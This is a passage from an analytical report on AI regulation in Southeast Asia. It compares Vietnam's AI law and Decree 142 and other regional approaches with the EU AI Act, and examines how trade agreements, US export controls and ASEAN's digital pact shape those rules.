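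Vietnam did not grant the moratorium, and the law took effect on schedule with its original transition periods. Systems in use before 1 March have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance, while new systems have no transition period. The government issued Decree 142, the main implementing rules, on 30 April and brought it into force the next day. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) reports that the duties to mark and label AI content applied immediately.

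Five American business groups tried again in May with a letter to the prime minister, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026). They asked him to give new systems 18 to 24 months from March to comply and to restore a dropped exemption from penalties for first offences.

Decision 33 gave the groups part of what they asked for. A listed system that goes into operation within six months after 15 August 2026 has until 1 March 2027 to comply. A system launched on the first day therefore has six and a half months, while one launched on 10 February 2027 has less than three weeks. The groups had also argued that AI which only supports a human decision should not be high-risk, and many of the final entries reflect that. It is unclear from the text whether the letter persuaded the government or the ministries already agreed.

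The state's delays gave companies further relief. On 5 June the portal through which providers must notify the ministry did not exist, and officials had announced no alternative, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A start-up that launched a medium-risk chatbot that week could not notify the ministry as required. In May, VCI Legal could not tell which organisations were licensed to assess high-risk systems.

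The fines are uncertain too. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports penalties of up to 200 million dong (under US$8,000) for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. The AI law repealed the AI chapter of that industry's main statute, so it is doubtful whether these fines cover breaches of the AI law. Even if they do, they are too small to matter much to a large foreign company.

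Neither the EU nor Vietnam had its assessment system ready. The EU postponed its deadline while Vietnam mostly kept its own, so Vietnam's high-risk duties will apply first. A new automated lending system will have to comply in Vietnam by March 2027 and in the EU by December 2027. For a surgical robot that counts as a regulated product in the EU, the EU deadline is 17 months after Vietnam's. If Vietnam were simply following Brussels, it would have copied the postponement.

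### One compliance file or two

A global company can reuse most of its EU AI Act compliance evidence in Vietnam, but not the formalities it completed under the Act. This would apply to the Frankfurt company that makes a credit-scoring tool for German banks if it wanted to sell the tool in Hanoi.

The company has to classify the tool again because the lists differ. With a credit officer in place, the tool is not high-risk in Vietnam. It may even be low-risk, since Decree 142 leaves various internal and back-office systems out of the higher levels, and in that case the company would have nothing to file. If the Hanoi bank wants loans approved automatically, the tool is high-risk and the company needs a full file.

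The company can reuse much of its European documentation for that file. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 recognises equivalent international technical documentation, and a data protection impact assessment can replace the risk classification file or form part of it. The company does not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. It should be able to use the same description of how it tested the tool, what data it used and how a person can intervene in both Europe and Vietnam.

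An EU conformity assessment does not automatically count in Vietnam. Where Vietnam requires outside certification, the assessor must be registered or recognised under Vietnamese law. The law only encourages mutual recognition of results between countries, so a certificate from a European body has no guaranteed effect. Where Vietnam accepts self-assessment, a company can check the evidence from its EU assessment against Vietnam's shorter requirements. The business groups also asked Vietnam to let companies rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. They asked three weeks after Decree 142 came out, so they evidently did not think its wording on documentation was enough.

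Several duties are purely local:

- **Presence.** The company needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or representative if certification is compulsory. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* records that the prime minister left a draft rule on local operations out of Decree 142. The requirement in the law itself remains, and its application to services sold online from abroad is unclear.
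- **Notification.** The company declares its classification on the ministry's portal, which issues an identification code.
- **Incidents.** Providers and deployers of any AI system must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and others within five working days, with a follow-up within 15 days. The AI Act generally allows providers of high-risk systems 15 days for a first report, and less for the gravest cases. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) notes that Vietnam's draft deadlines were tighter.

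Vietnam requires almost nothing extra from developers of base models. Decree 142 classifies AI systems and considers a model only as part of a system, as index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains. Vietnam doesn't require an equivalent of the documents that OpenAI prepares for the EU's AI Office. But ChatGPT is a system, and if it counts as medium-risk, OpenAI has to file a classification and explain the system to officials when they ask.

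Watermarks are the easiest EU compliance measure to reuse in Vietnam. Vietnam requires machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video, and accepts metadata, digital signatures and similar methods, so the marks that companies already apply for the EU should qualify. Vietnam's rule can also strengthen the de facto Brussels Effect, because each country that requires marks reduces the number of customers for an unmarked version and gives companies slightly less reason to make one.

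For high-risk systems, companies may end up adapting their Vietnamese files for the EU instead of the reverse. Few providers will have finished an EU conformity assessment by March 2027, because the EU does not require one until December 2027. A company that sells automated lending software in both markets could therefore write its first complete file for Vietnam.

### Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore

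Thailand's AI bill was still a draft in September 2026. In 2022 a government agency published a draft decree that divided AI into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk uses, much as the European Commission had proposed in 2021. In 2025 another agency consulted on principles for a law that would instead let each sector's regulator decide which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk. The financial regulator would decide for banks, for example, and the health authorities for hospitals.

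Vietnam and Thailand both moved away from the EU's rules as drafting went on. A ministry that has to produce a text quickly will borrow the most complete one available, but the borrowed parts then have to get past other ministries, local companies and foreign lobbyists. Two cases are not many, but counting drafts would probably overstate the de jure effect.

Malaysia is at an earlier stage. It published voluntary guidelines with seven principles in 2024, set up a National AI Office that December, and has since moved towards legislation. Liu describes the result as a proposed framework and a consultation paper. These come before a bill, so there are not yet any definitions or duties to compare with the AI Act. Liu also finds that Malaysia, like Vietnam and Thailand, combines control of risks with state-led efforts to build an AI industry.

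Singapore has no general AI law. Liu calls its approach the "adjacent-law model", because the government relies on general and sector-specific laws that already apply to AI and adds voluntary frameworks that it revises often. Singapore has legislated where it saw a specific gap. Since 2024, for example, it has banned publishing realistic AI-made or manipulated content during an election that shows a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. That is stricter than the AI Act, which would require only a label.

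The Monetary Authority of Singapore governs much of banks' use of AI through its supervision. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines under which banks would keep an inventory of their AI, rate how much each use matters and set controls to match. Banks in Singapore could end up with much the same safeguards as banks in Frankfurt without an EU-style AI law.

Liu uses Singapore to argue that having an AI act is a poor measure of how well a country governs AI, and that a state with capable regulators and dense existing law can credibly manage without one. Vietnam's missing portal supports the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on the field. Once Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act takes effect, an employer that uses software to reject applicants because of their race will be liable under it. But while the EU AI Act requires employers to tell applicants that software ranked them, applicants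 in Singapore have no general right to know, so those who are rejected may never find out that they have a case.

### Indonesia and the Philippines

Neither Indonesia nor the Philippines appears in Liu's count of recent AI legislation. Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia* describes a pattern that both countries fit, in which voluntary AI guidance supplements existing binding laws.

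The bank in Jakarta has to follow the 2022 data protection law, which gives people the right to object to fully automated decisions. Indonesia's financial regulator published guidance on AI governance for banks in 2025. A ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023, and in 2025 the government drafted two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. None of these requires the integrator to undergo a conformity assessment or the bank to keep logs for six months. Indonesia can still act firmly without an AI statute, as it did when it blocked Grok in January 2026.

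In the Philippines, members of Congress have filed many AI bills, some of which would create a national AI body, but the binding rules still come mainly from the Data Privacy Act of 2012. In December 2024 the National Privacy Commission issued an advisory on how that law applies to AI, covering transparency, accountability and meaningful human intervention. The hospital in Manila therefore has duties towards the patients whose data its triage software uses, but nobody has to certify how the software ranks them, even though a mistake could kill someone.

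### Lifted or adapted

Lawyers who advise companies in Vietnam tend to emphasise the resemblance between its AI law and the EU AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes the Act as a considerable influence on the law, with many concepts "lifted" from it. Baker McKenzie's comparison of the final law with the Act is more cautious, finding similar terms but "many discrepancies".

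Liu compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore and finds that none of them reproduces the EU framework. They share principles with it but differ sharply in scope, risk classification, institutions, liability and test schemes. Liu calls this selective adaptation and says it counts against strong accounts of a de jure Brussels effect, in which countries copy EU law.

The law firms and Liu disagree less than they seem to, because they focus on different things. Law firms write for foreign clients who already know the AI Act and find the shared vocabulary useful. Liu is interested in how the regimes work, and on that question the legal texts support Liu. The EU sets heavy or specific duties for credit-scoring tools, hiring tools and base models. In Vietnam, credit-scoring tools usually fall outside the high-risk list, hiring tools aren't on it, and base models have no duties of their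 own.

"Selective adaptation" is a loose description, however. It would fit almost any law that is partly borrowed, and few defenders of the Brussels effect expect exact copies. A more useful question is which duties exist in Vietnam because the EU had them first. Good candidates are the division between providers and deployers, the conformity assessment of high-risk systems and the labelling rule for deepfakes. For those, the de jure effect has reached one Southeast Asian country. Thailand may follow, depending on which provisions remain in its bill. The other countries do not yet have enough AI law to test.

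Partial copying creates work for companies that sell across the region. An integrator with customers in Hanoi, Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur may soon have to classify the same loan tool three times, under laws that use the same terms for different lists. Liu therefore thinks ASEAN's next task is to make these regimes work together without making them identical. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that outsiders could exploit such a patchwork by choosing the weakest regulator.

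These regimes may also stop sharing a meaning of "trustworthy." Liu points out that in AI guidance, trustworthiness is a property of a system that a company shows through testing and oversight, while governments that are choosing sides on technology increasingly judge it by where the system comes from. A bank in Hanoi that picked a Chinese model with excellent documentation could meet the first standard and fail the second.

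## Trade agreements and outside pressure on AI rules

The EU could offer Southeast Asian governments lower tariffs in return for adopting rules like the AI Act. Such a treaty would not be a Brussels effect, but it could give a loan applicant in Jakarta the same protection. So far the EU's trade agreements in the region include no such exchange. They protect companies from some kinds of regulation and leave each side free to regulate AI or not. The United States uses trade and export controls more forcefully, though mostly for purposes other than AI safety.

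### How much of the trade involves AI

In 2023 China accounted for about a fifth of ASEAN's trade in goods, the United States for about 11% and the EU for about 8%. But American companies invested the most in the region that year, about $74 billion, compared with about $25 billion from European companies and about $17 billion from Chinese ones.

National figures for the EU are similar. The EU takes 6.6% of Indonesia's exports, worth $17.3 billion (The Jakarta Post, *Buffering the shock*, 2025), and accounts for 7.5% of Singapore's goods trade (The Asset). Indonesia depends on the relationship more than the EU does. The EU is Indonesia's fifth-largest trading partner (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia, EU sign long-awaited trade deal*, 2025), while Indonesia ranks 33rd among the EU's partners (European Parliament, *The EU-Indonesia Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement (CEPA)*, 2025).

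Most of Indonesia's exports to the EU have nothing to do with AI. The European Commission's *Key elements of the EU-Indonesia Trade Agreement and Investment Protection Agreement* (2025) names palm oil, textiles and footwear as the Indonesian industries that gain most. The EU bought €17.5 billion of goods from Indonesia in 2024 and €3.1 billion of services in 2023. Even if all those services used AI, they would make up only about 15% of the combined total.

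Singapore is the exception. Its services trade with the EU exceeded S$110 billion in 2023, more than its goods trade with the EU in 2025. The Asset reports that companies now deliver more than half of those services digitally. A Singapore integrator that sells its loan tool to a bank in Frankfurt is part of this trade.

Electronics are harder to classify. They dominate exports from Malaysia and Vietnam, but the AI Act applies to AI systems and models, so it places no obligations on a chip packaged in Penang, even if the chip runs AI models. The Act's obligations are light for the phone from Vietnam and heavy for the Malaysian medical device. Customs codes don't record whether a device contains AI, so nobody can use trade statistics to work out what share of exports the Act affects.

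### What the agreements say about AI

| Country | Agreement with the EU | What it says about AI | General AI law at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Free trade agreement since 2019; digital trade agreement since February 2026 | A topic for cooperation | None |
| Vietnam | Free trade agreement since August 2020 | Nothing | In force since March 2026 |
| Indonesia | Signed on 21 November 2026 | No chapter on AI | None |
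| Philippines | "Substantial agreement" in September 2026 | Not yet signed | None |
| Malaysia | Under negotiation | Not yet signed | Consultation paper |
| Thailand | Under negotiation | Not yet signed | Draft |

The Singapore row relies on the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026). For Indonesia, Winarto expects the agreement to take effect in early 2027, once the European Parliament has approved it (*EU and Indonesia Sign Trade Deal After 10 Years of Negotiations*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *EU-Indonesia* (2026) authorises provisional application, which can bring parts of an agreement into effect before ratification is complete. The Philippine row relies on The Business Times' *EU and Philippines reach ‘substantial agreement’ on free-trade deal* (2026), and the last two rows rely on *From Connectivity to Compliance*, which the Brussels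 think tank EIAS wrote in early 2026.

The agreement with Vietnam predates the AI Act. Its short section on electronic commerce bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and sets up a dialogue on matters such as electronic signatures and spam.

The digital trade agreement with Singapore is much more detailed, and its verbs show which parts are binding. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, each side "shall" have laws against deceptive online selling and "shall not" require companies to store data on its territory, subject to exceptions. On AI, the two sides only "affirm" that an earlier partnership is the main framework for their cooperation, so Singapore could abandon AI Verify, its testing framework, without breaching the agreement.

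AI also appears among the exceptions. Either side may restrict data flows to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, if the restriction is no greater than necessary. *Agreement on digital trade* (2024), the version that the negotiators published in August 2024, lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those objectives. The clause permits AI rules but does not require them. Another article forbids either side to require prior authorisation for a service only because it is online. A footnote in the 2024 version allows authorisation on other policy grounds, so the article should allow a safety check on high-risk AI.

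Indonesia's agreement is broadly similar. The chapter list in the European Commission's *EU-Indonesia Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* includes a chapter on digital trade but none on AI. The Commission's summary describes binding rules on data flows, electronic contracts, consumer protection and source code, as well as a dialogue on regulatory questions. The two sides recognise privacy as a fundamental right, wording typical of Europe, but each keeps control of its own data protection law.

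The part about cars shows how a trade agreement can spread rules. When the agreement takes effect, Indonesia must accept European vehicles certified under 86 United Nations vehicle regulations. By 2033, it must base its own new technical regulations for vehicles on the UN ones. The Commission describes this as "embedding EU regulatory preferences internationally". Nothing comparable exists for AI. One practical reason is that the EU's own technical standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished, while the UN vehicle rules are decades old and used by many countries.

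EIAS sees more potential in trade talks. It argues that a shared interest in AI has sped up the EU's negotiations with Malaysia and helped those with the Philippines and Thailand, and that agreements with individual countries could lead to wider alignment. The first claim may well be right, since governments like to sign deals about new technology, but those deals won't necessarily contain AI rules. Neither of the two that the EU concluded after adopting the AI Act, with Singapore and Indonesia, contains any.

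### Source code and audits

Both recent agreements restrict governments' ability to demand source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), a paper by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, explains that these restrictions respond to cases where some countries made foreign companies hand over their code in return for a licence to operate, and the code then leaked to competitors.

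Under Article 11 of the Singapore agreement, neither side may require access to the source code of software owned by a person or company of the other side as a condition for importing, selling or using that software. Singapore could not, for example, require a Frankfurt company to deposit the code of its credit-scoring tool with a ministry before first selling the tool to a bank in Singapore.

The ban has wide exceptions. Regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies may demand source code, before or after a sale, to check compliance with laws that pursue a legitimate public policy objective, but they must protect it against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator may also order a company to change its code. Companies can still agree to share code by contract, so a buyer in Singapore can negotiate for as much access as its bargaining power allows.

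BEUC fears that the drafting could still hamper enforcement of the AI Act. The clause's language partly draws on the general exceptions in world trade law, which BEUC says have been used successfully only twice in nearly 48 attempts. The digital rights group EDRi (2025) also sees such clauses as barriers to software oversight, despite their exceptions. On 13 November 2025, the European Parliament nevertheless approved the agreement and rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion on the data and source code clauses, according to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*.

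The danger to official audits looks small. The article in the Singapore text does not affect regulators' right to demand code for audits, which is stronger protection than a general exception that a government has to argue for afterwards. The AI Act also limits access to source code more than BEUC's argument might suggest. Under Article 74, an authority can demand a high-risk system's code only if it needs the code to judge compliance, and only after testing and documents have proved insufficient.

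An audit of an AI system usually depends on things other than source code. To find out whether a loan tool treats two districts of Jakarta differently, an auditor can submit thousands of invented applicants who differ only in their address and compare the scores. This requires access to the working tool, and perhaps to the training data. An auditor can learn little about a large model's behaviour from the code that runs it, because that behaviour depends mostly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. The Singapore agreement doesn't define source code, so a company could argue that the term covers weights. If a tribunal agreed, a state would need to use one of the exceptions to inspect them.

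The clause is a more serious obstacle for universities, journalists and consumer groups, which are not on the list of bodies that may demand code. If Singapore passed a law that required sellers of hiring software to show their code to independent researchers, a German seller would have a good argument that the law broke the agreement. An American or Chinese seller would not, because the clause protects only software owned in the EU or Singapore. The American and Chinese companies that make most of the region's base models therefore get no protection unless a subsidiary in the EU or Singapore owns the software.

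### Whose certificates count

A trade agreement could also help by recognising conformity assessments, so that a company could have its product tested once and sell it in both places. The Singapore agreement requires the two sides only to "endeavour" to use such mechanisms, and that article doesn't mention AI.

Indonesia went further, but only for goods. It agreed to accept certificates and test reports from accredited EU bodies for electronics, machinery and energy-efficient products. This could matter for AI built into machines, which now falls under the EU's machinery law. A European certificate for an industrial robot may in future also cover the safety of its software. Whether Indonesia would have to accept that part depends on how officials read the commitment. Either way, the EU rule would reach a factory in Surabaya through a European product, and Indonesian robot makers would have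 no obligations under it.

The maker of the Malaysian medical device needs the EU to recognise assessments done in Malaysia. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can authorise an assessment body in another country to certify high-risk AI, if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets equivalent requirements. A laboratory in Kuala Lumpur could then approve the device for sale in the EU. None of the EU's agreements with Singapore, Vietnam or Indonesia sets up this arrangement for AI. Such an arrangement would not affect the loan tool, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products.

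Indonesia did accept limits on how it makes technical rules for goods. Once the agreement applies, it must give the public at least 60 days to comment on a new rule and generally leave six months between publishing the rule and bringing it into force. Vietnam brought its main AI decree into force the day after issuing it, which Indonesia could not do with a technical rule on AI in, say, cars or medical devices. European companies would gain time and a chance to object, which could make an Indonesian rule more like the EU's, or weaker.

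### A reward for copying

Governments have a reason to copy the GDPR that they don't have for the AI Act. If the Commission decides that a country's data protection is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's, companies can send personal data there without extra safeguards. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) cites a study that found up to 14% more digital trade for countries with such a decision.

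Bhatti, of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that generally opposes EU technology rules, calls the EU's adequacy system "regulatory imperialism". Bhatti argues that poorer countries adopt European rules to keep their access to the market, pay the costs, and then don't get an adequacy decision. Bhatti counts only two countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay, among the 16 adequacy decisions in operation. No Southeast Asian country has one, although Thailand and Indonesia followed the GDPR closely.

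The strongest part of Bhatti's argument is that copying the GDPR rarely brought governments the reward they sought, but this undermines the rest. If they had copied it mainly for the reward, they should have lost interest once this became clear. Instead, Vietnam and Brunei both adopted general data protection rules in 2025. Bhatti's evidence of economic damage is also weak for Southeast Asia. The study Bhatti cites found that data restrictions cut Indonesia's output by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018, but those restrictions were Indonesia's own policy. The GDPR only began to apply in 2018, and Indonesia's data protection law came four years later.

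The AI Act gives foreign governments little trade incentive to copy it. A government that did so would gain no easier access for its exporters, because each product has to meet the Act on its own. A Malaysian device maker would have to do the same assessment for Europe whether or not Malaysia had an identical law. An identical law would spare the company a second set of compliance documents, but parliament would have to weigh that modest benefit against opposition from companies that sell only at home.

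The usual objection within Southeast Asian countries is cost. EIAS repeats the estimate of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system and notes that between 97% and 99% of ASEAN's businesses are small or very small. The estimate wouldn't apply to many of these businesses, since a restaurant with a booking chatbot, for example, has no high-risk system. The figures still explain why a Philippine minister would hesitate. EIAS proposes negotiating easier terms for small firms, using the EU's partnership with Singapore as a model.

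### Pressure from the United States

Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in October 2025. Fulcrum reports that its terms discourage Malaysia from making preferential deals with "a country that jeopardises essential US interests". If Malaysia made one, the US tariff on its goods could return to the 24% announced in April 2025. The terms are clearly aimed at China rather than the EU, but Malaysian officials negotiating digital rules with the EU now have to consider how the United States will interpret those rules.

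The threat weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used for those tariffs did not authorise them. The US government still has other legal ways to impose tariffs.

In the same agreement, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes or make American cloud and social media companies pay into a Malaysian fund. Cambodia also gave up digital services taxes in a similar agreement signed the same day. In a joint statement in July 2025, Indonesia promised to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection under Indonesian law. Indonesia had taken the idea of adequacy from Europe and used it to satisfy Washington, even though the United States has no general federal privacy law.

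These commitments make some AI rules riskier to write, although none of them is about AI safety or stops Indonesia from requiring banks to allow human review of loan refusals. Duties on the developers of the largest models, like those in the AI Act, would fall mainly on American companies, and US officials could call them discriminatory. Malaysia would face much less risk in regulating its own hospitals and banks.

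Lobbyists apply similar pressure. American business groups asked Vietnam to delay its AI law, and think tanks like Bhatti's urge governments to reject "wholesale adoption" of EU rules. No government in the region has proposed wholesale adoption in a final text, so it's hard to credit the campaign with preventing it. Bhatti also recommends flexible rules and regional cooperation, which ASEAN was already pursuing.

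### Chips and Chinese suppliers

US export controls on AI chips affect the region much more quickly than any trade agreement. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes a new rule that names four ASEAN countries. It has three main parts:

- Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia (or Brazil) needs a US licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
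- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to serve companies with headquarters in China, above a threshold so low that it covers almost any AI data centre.
- Chipmakers such as TSMC need a licence to make chips designed in China or in the four countries.

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese, and it exceeds 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

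The rule controls who may use powerful chips. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't cover matters such as whether a bank's loan officer can overrule an AI system's score. It still shows how American and European influence differ. The EU controls access to its market, which a company can ignore if it doesn't sell there, while the United States controls an input that nobody in Southeast Asia can currently replace. A Malaysian government that is relying on data centres will assign its best officials to American licences before it assigns them to alignment with a European law that places no obligations on it.

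The rule might even help the EU slightly. If American cloud companies take the space Chinese tenants leave, more of the region's AI will run on services from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which signed the EU's Code of Practice. The effect on the Jakarta bank would probably be small, because Chinese tenants mostly rent this capacity to train models or to serve users worldwide, and a bank needs far fewer chips to run a model that someone else has trained.

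Chinese developers also reach the region through open models, which anyone can download and which the controls on data centres barely affect. Fulcrum puts these models' share of global use at about 30% at the end of 2025, up from 13% at the start of the year. Malaysia announced in May 2025 that its national AI system used a model from DeepSeek. Fulcrum also finds that China's ideas about AI governance have had little influence in Southeast Asia compared with those of the OECD or the EU. China instead influences the region through cheap, capable products that come without rules and without the documents that the AI Act requires of developers who restrict their licences.

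Finance follows a similar pattern. Lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) for the region's data centres since 2023. By Garcia Herrero's count of known lenders, ASEAN banks supplied 31% of the money, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese banks matter more than their share suggests, because 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which reportedly plans to use the loan for data centres in the region. European banks could in principle attach conditions to their loans, as a European parent company can. But a lender to a data centre worries about the centre's tenants and electricity supply, and has no reason to ask how a tenant's customers review job applications.

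### ASEAN's own agreement

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the agreement took several years to negotiate and reflected differences in how prepared the members were, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that the agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI, and that ASEAN wants it to start in early 2027.

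The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a treaty, unlike ASEAN's guides on AI, so it could eventually give the region its first shared commitments on AI. That is unlikely to happen soon, because the early projects are digital payments, digital identities and electronic trade documents, and countries will move at different speeds. Before the signing, Fulcrum expected AI to appear in a chapter on emerging issues, which would help to align standards and good practice. Such a chapter would be much closer to the cooperation article in the EU–Singapore agreement than to a list of duties for companies.

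The EU is not a party, so any European content would have to come through the members. One opening is the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, which according to EIAS recognises the importance of AI risk classifications that match global ones. If ASEAN agreed on a common list of high-risk uses, the EU's and Vietnam's lists would both be obvious starting points, and Vietnam's has the advantage of coming from a member.

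### The EU's own delay

In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. EIAS had already argued that delays in implementing the Act were undermining the EU's credibility as a global standard-setter. This is plausible, because a government considering copying a law wants to see it work, and nobody can yet see how rules such as those on credit scoring turn out in practice. The postponement also gave lobbyists an example to cite, and those in Vietnam did so before it was final.

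A delay also gives other countries time. By 2028 a ministry in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur should be able to read finished technical standards, the Commission's guidelines and perhaps a first year of decisions by national authorities. It could copy the corrected law instead of the 2024 text and leave out whatever failed. The Malaysian device maker has until August 2028 to prepare, and that time may decide whether it stays in the European market.

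The order of events suggests that the EU's delay has had little effect on governments so far. Thailand dropped its EU-style draft in favour of sector-by-sector rules in its 2025 consultation, before the Commission proposed the postponement that November. Singapore had chosen voluntary guidance years earlier. The delay could most plausibly have influenced Vietnam, where the National Assembly passed a lighter law three weeks after the Commission's proposal. But domestic industrial policy explains most of what Vietnam cut, and Vietnam kept its own deadlines when the EU moved its deadlines back.

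The reply works better for companies than for governments, because exporters know they will have to comply and can use the extra months. No government in the region seems to have announced that it is waiting for the EU's standards before it legislates, so it is still only a hope that delay will lead to better copies of the EU rules.

### What trade with Europe explains

The table of agreements shows no tendency for countries with closer trade ties to the EU to have AI laws more like the EU's. That pattern should appear if trade ties spread AI rules from government to government. Singapore has the deepest digital agreement with the EU and no general AI law. Vietnam has the law that borrows most from the AI Act, but its trade agreement doesn't mention AI. Thailand started with an EU-style draft when it had no agreement with the EU. Six countries are too few for a statistical test, but a strong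 effect should be visible even in six.

The tariff gains are also too general to push Indonesia toward EU AI rules. CNA's *EU, Indonesia officially sign 'ambitious' trade deal* (2026) reports the EU's projection that the agreement will make Indonesia's economy €27 billion larger by 2042 than it would otherwise be, which is roughly 2% of its present size. Indonesia gets that in return for opening its market to European cars, machines and food, and the EU did not make any of it depend on how Indonesian banks use AI.

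Trade explains the behaviour of particular companies much better. The Malaysian device maker, the Manila recruitment firm and the Singapore integrator with a customer in Frankfurt will all prepare documents because they sell to Europe, and would do so without any agreement between governments. A trade agreement can add to their number. If lower tariffs and easier digital sales lead another hundred Indonesian software firms to look for European customers, some of them will write test reports and build override buttons they would otherwise have skipped, and may keep the buttons in the version they sell at home. Trade would then have affected AI in Indonesia as a side effect of selling software, but it would not have reached the bank that buys from a vendor with no European customers.
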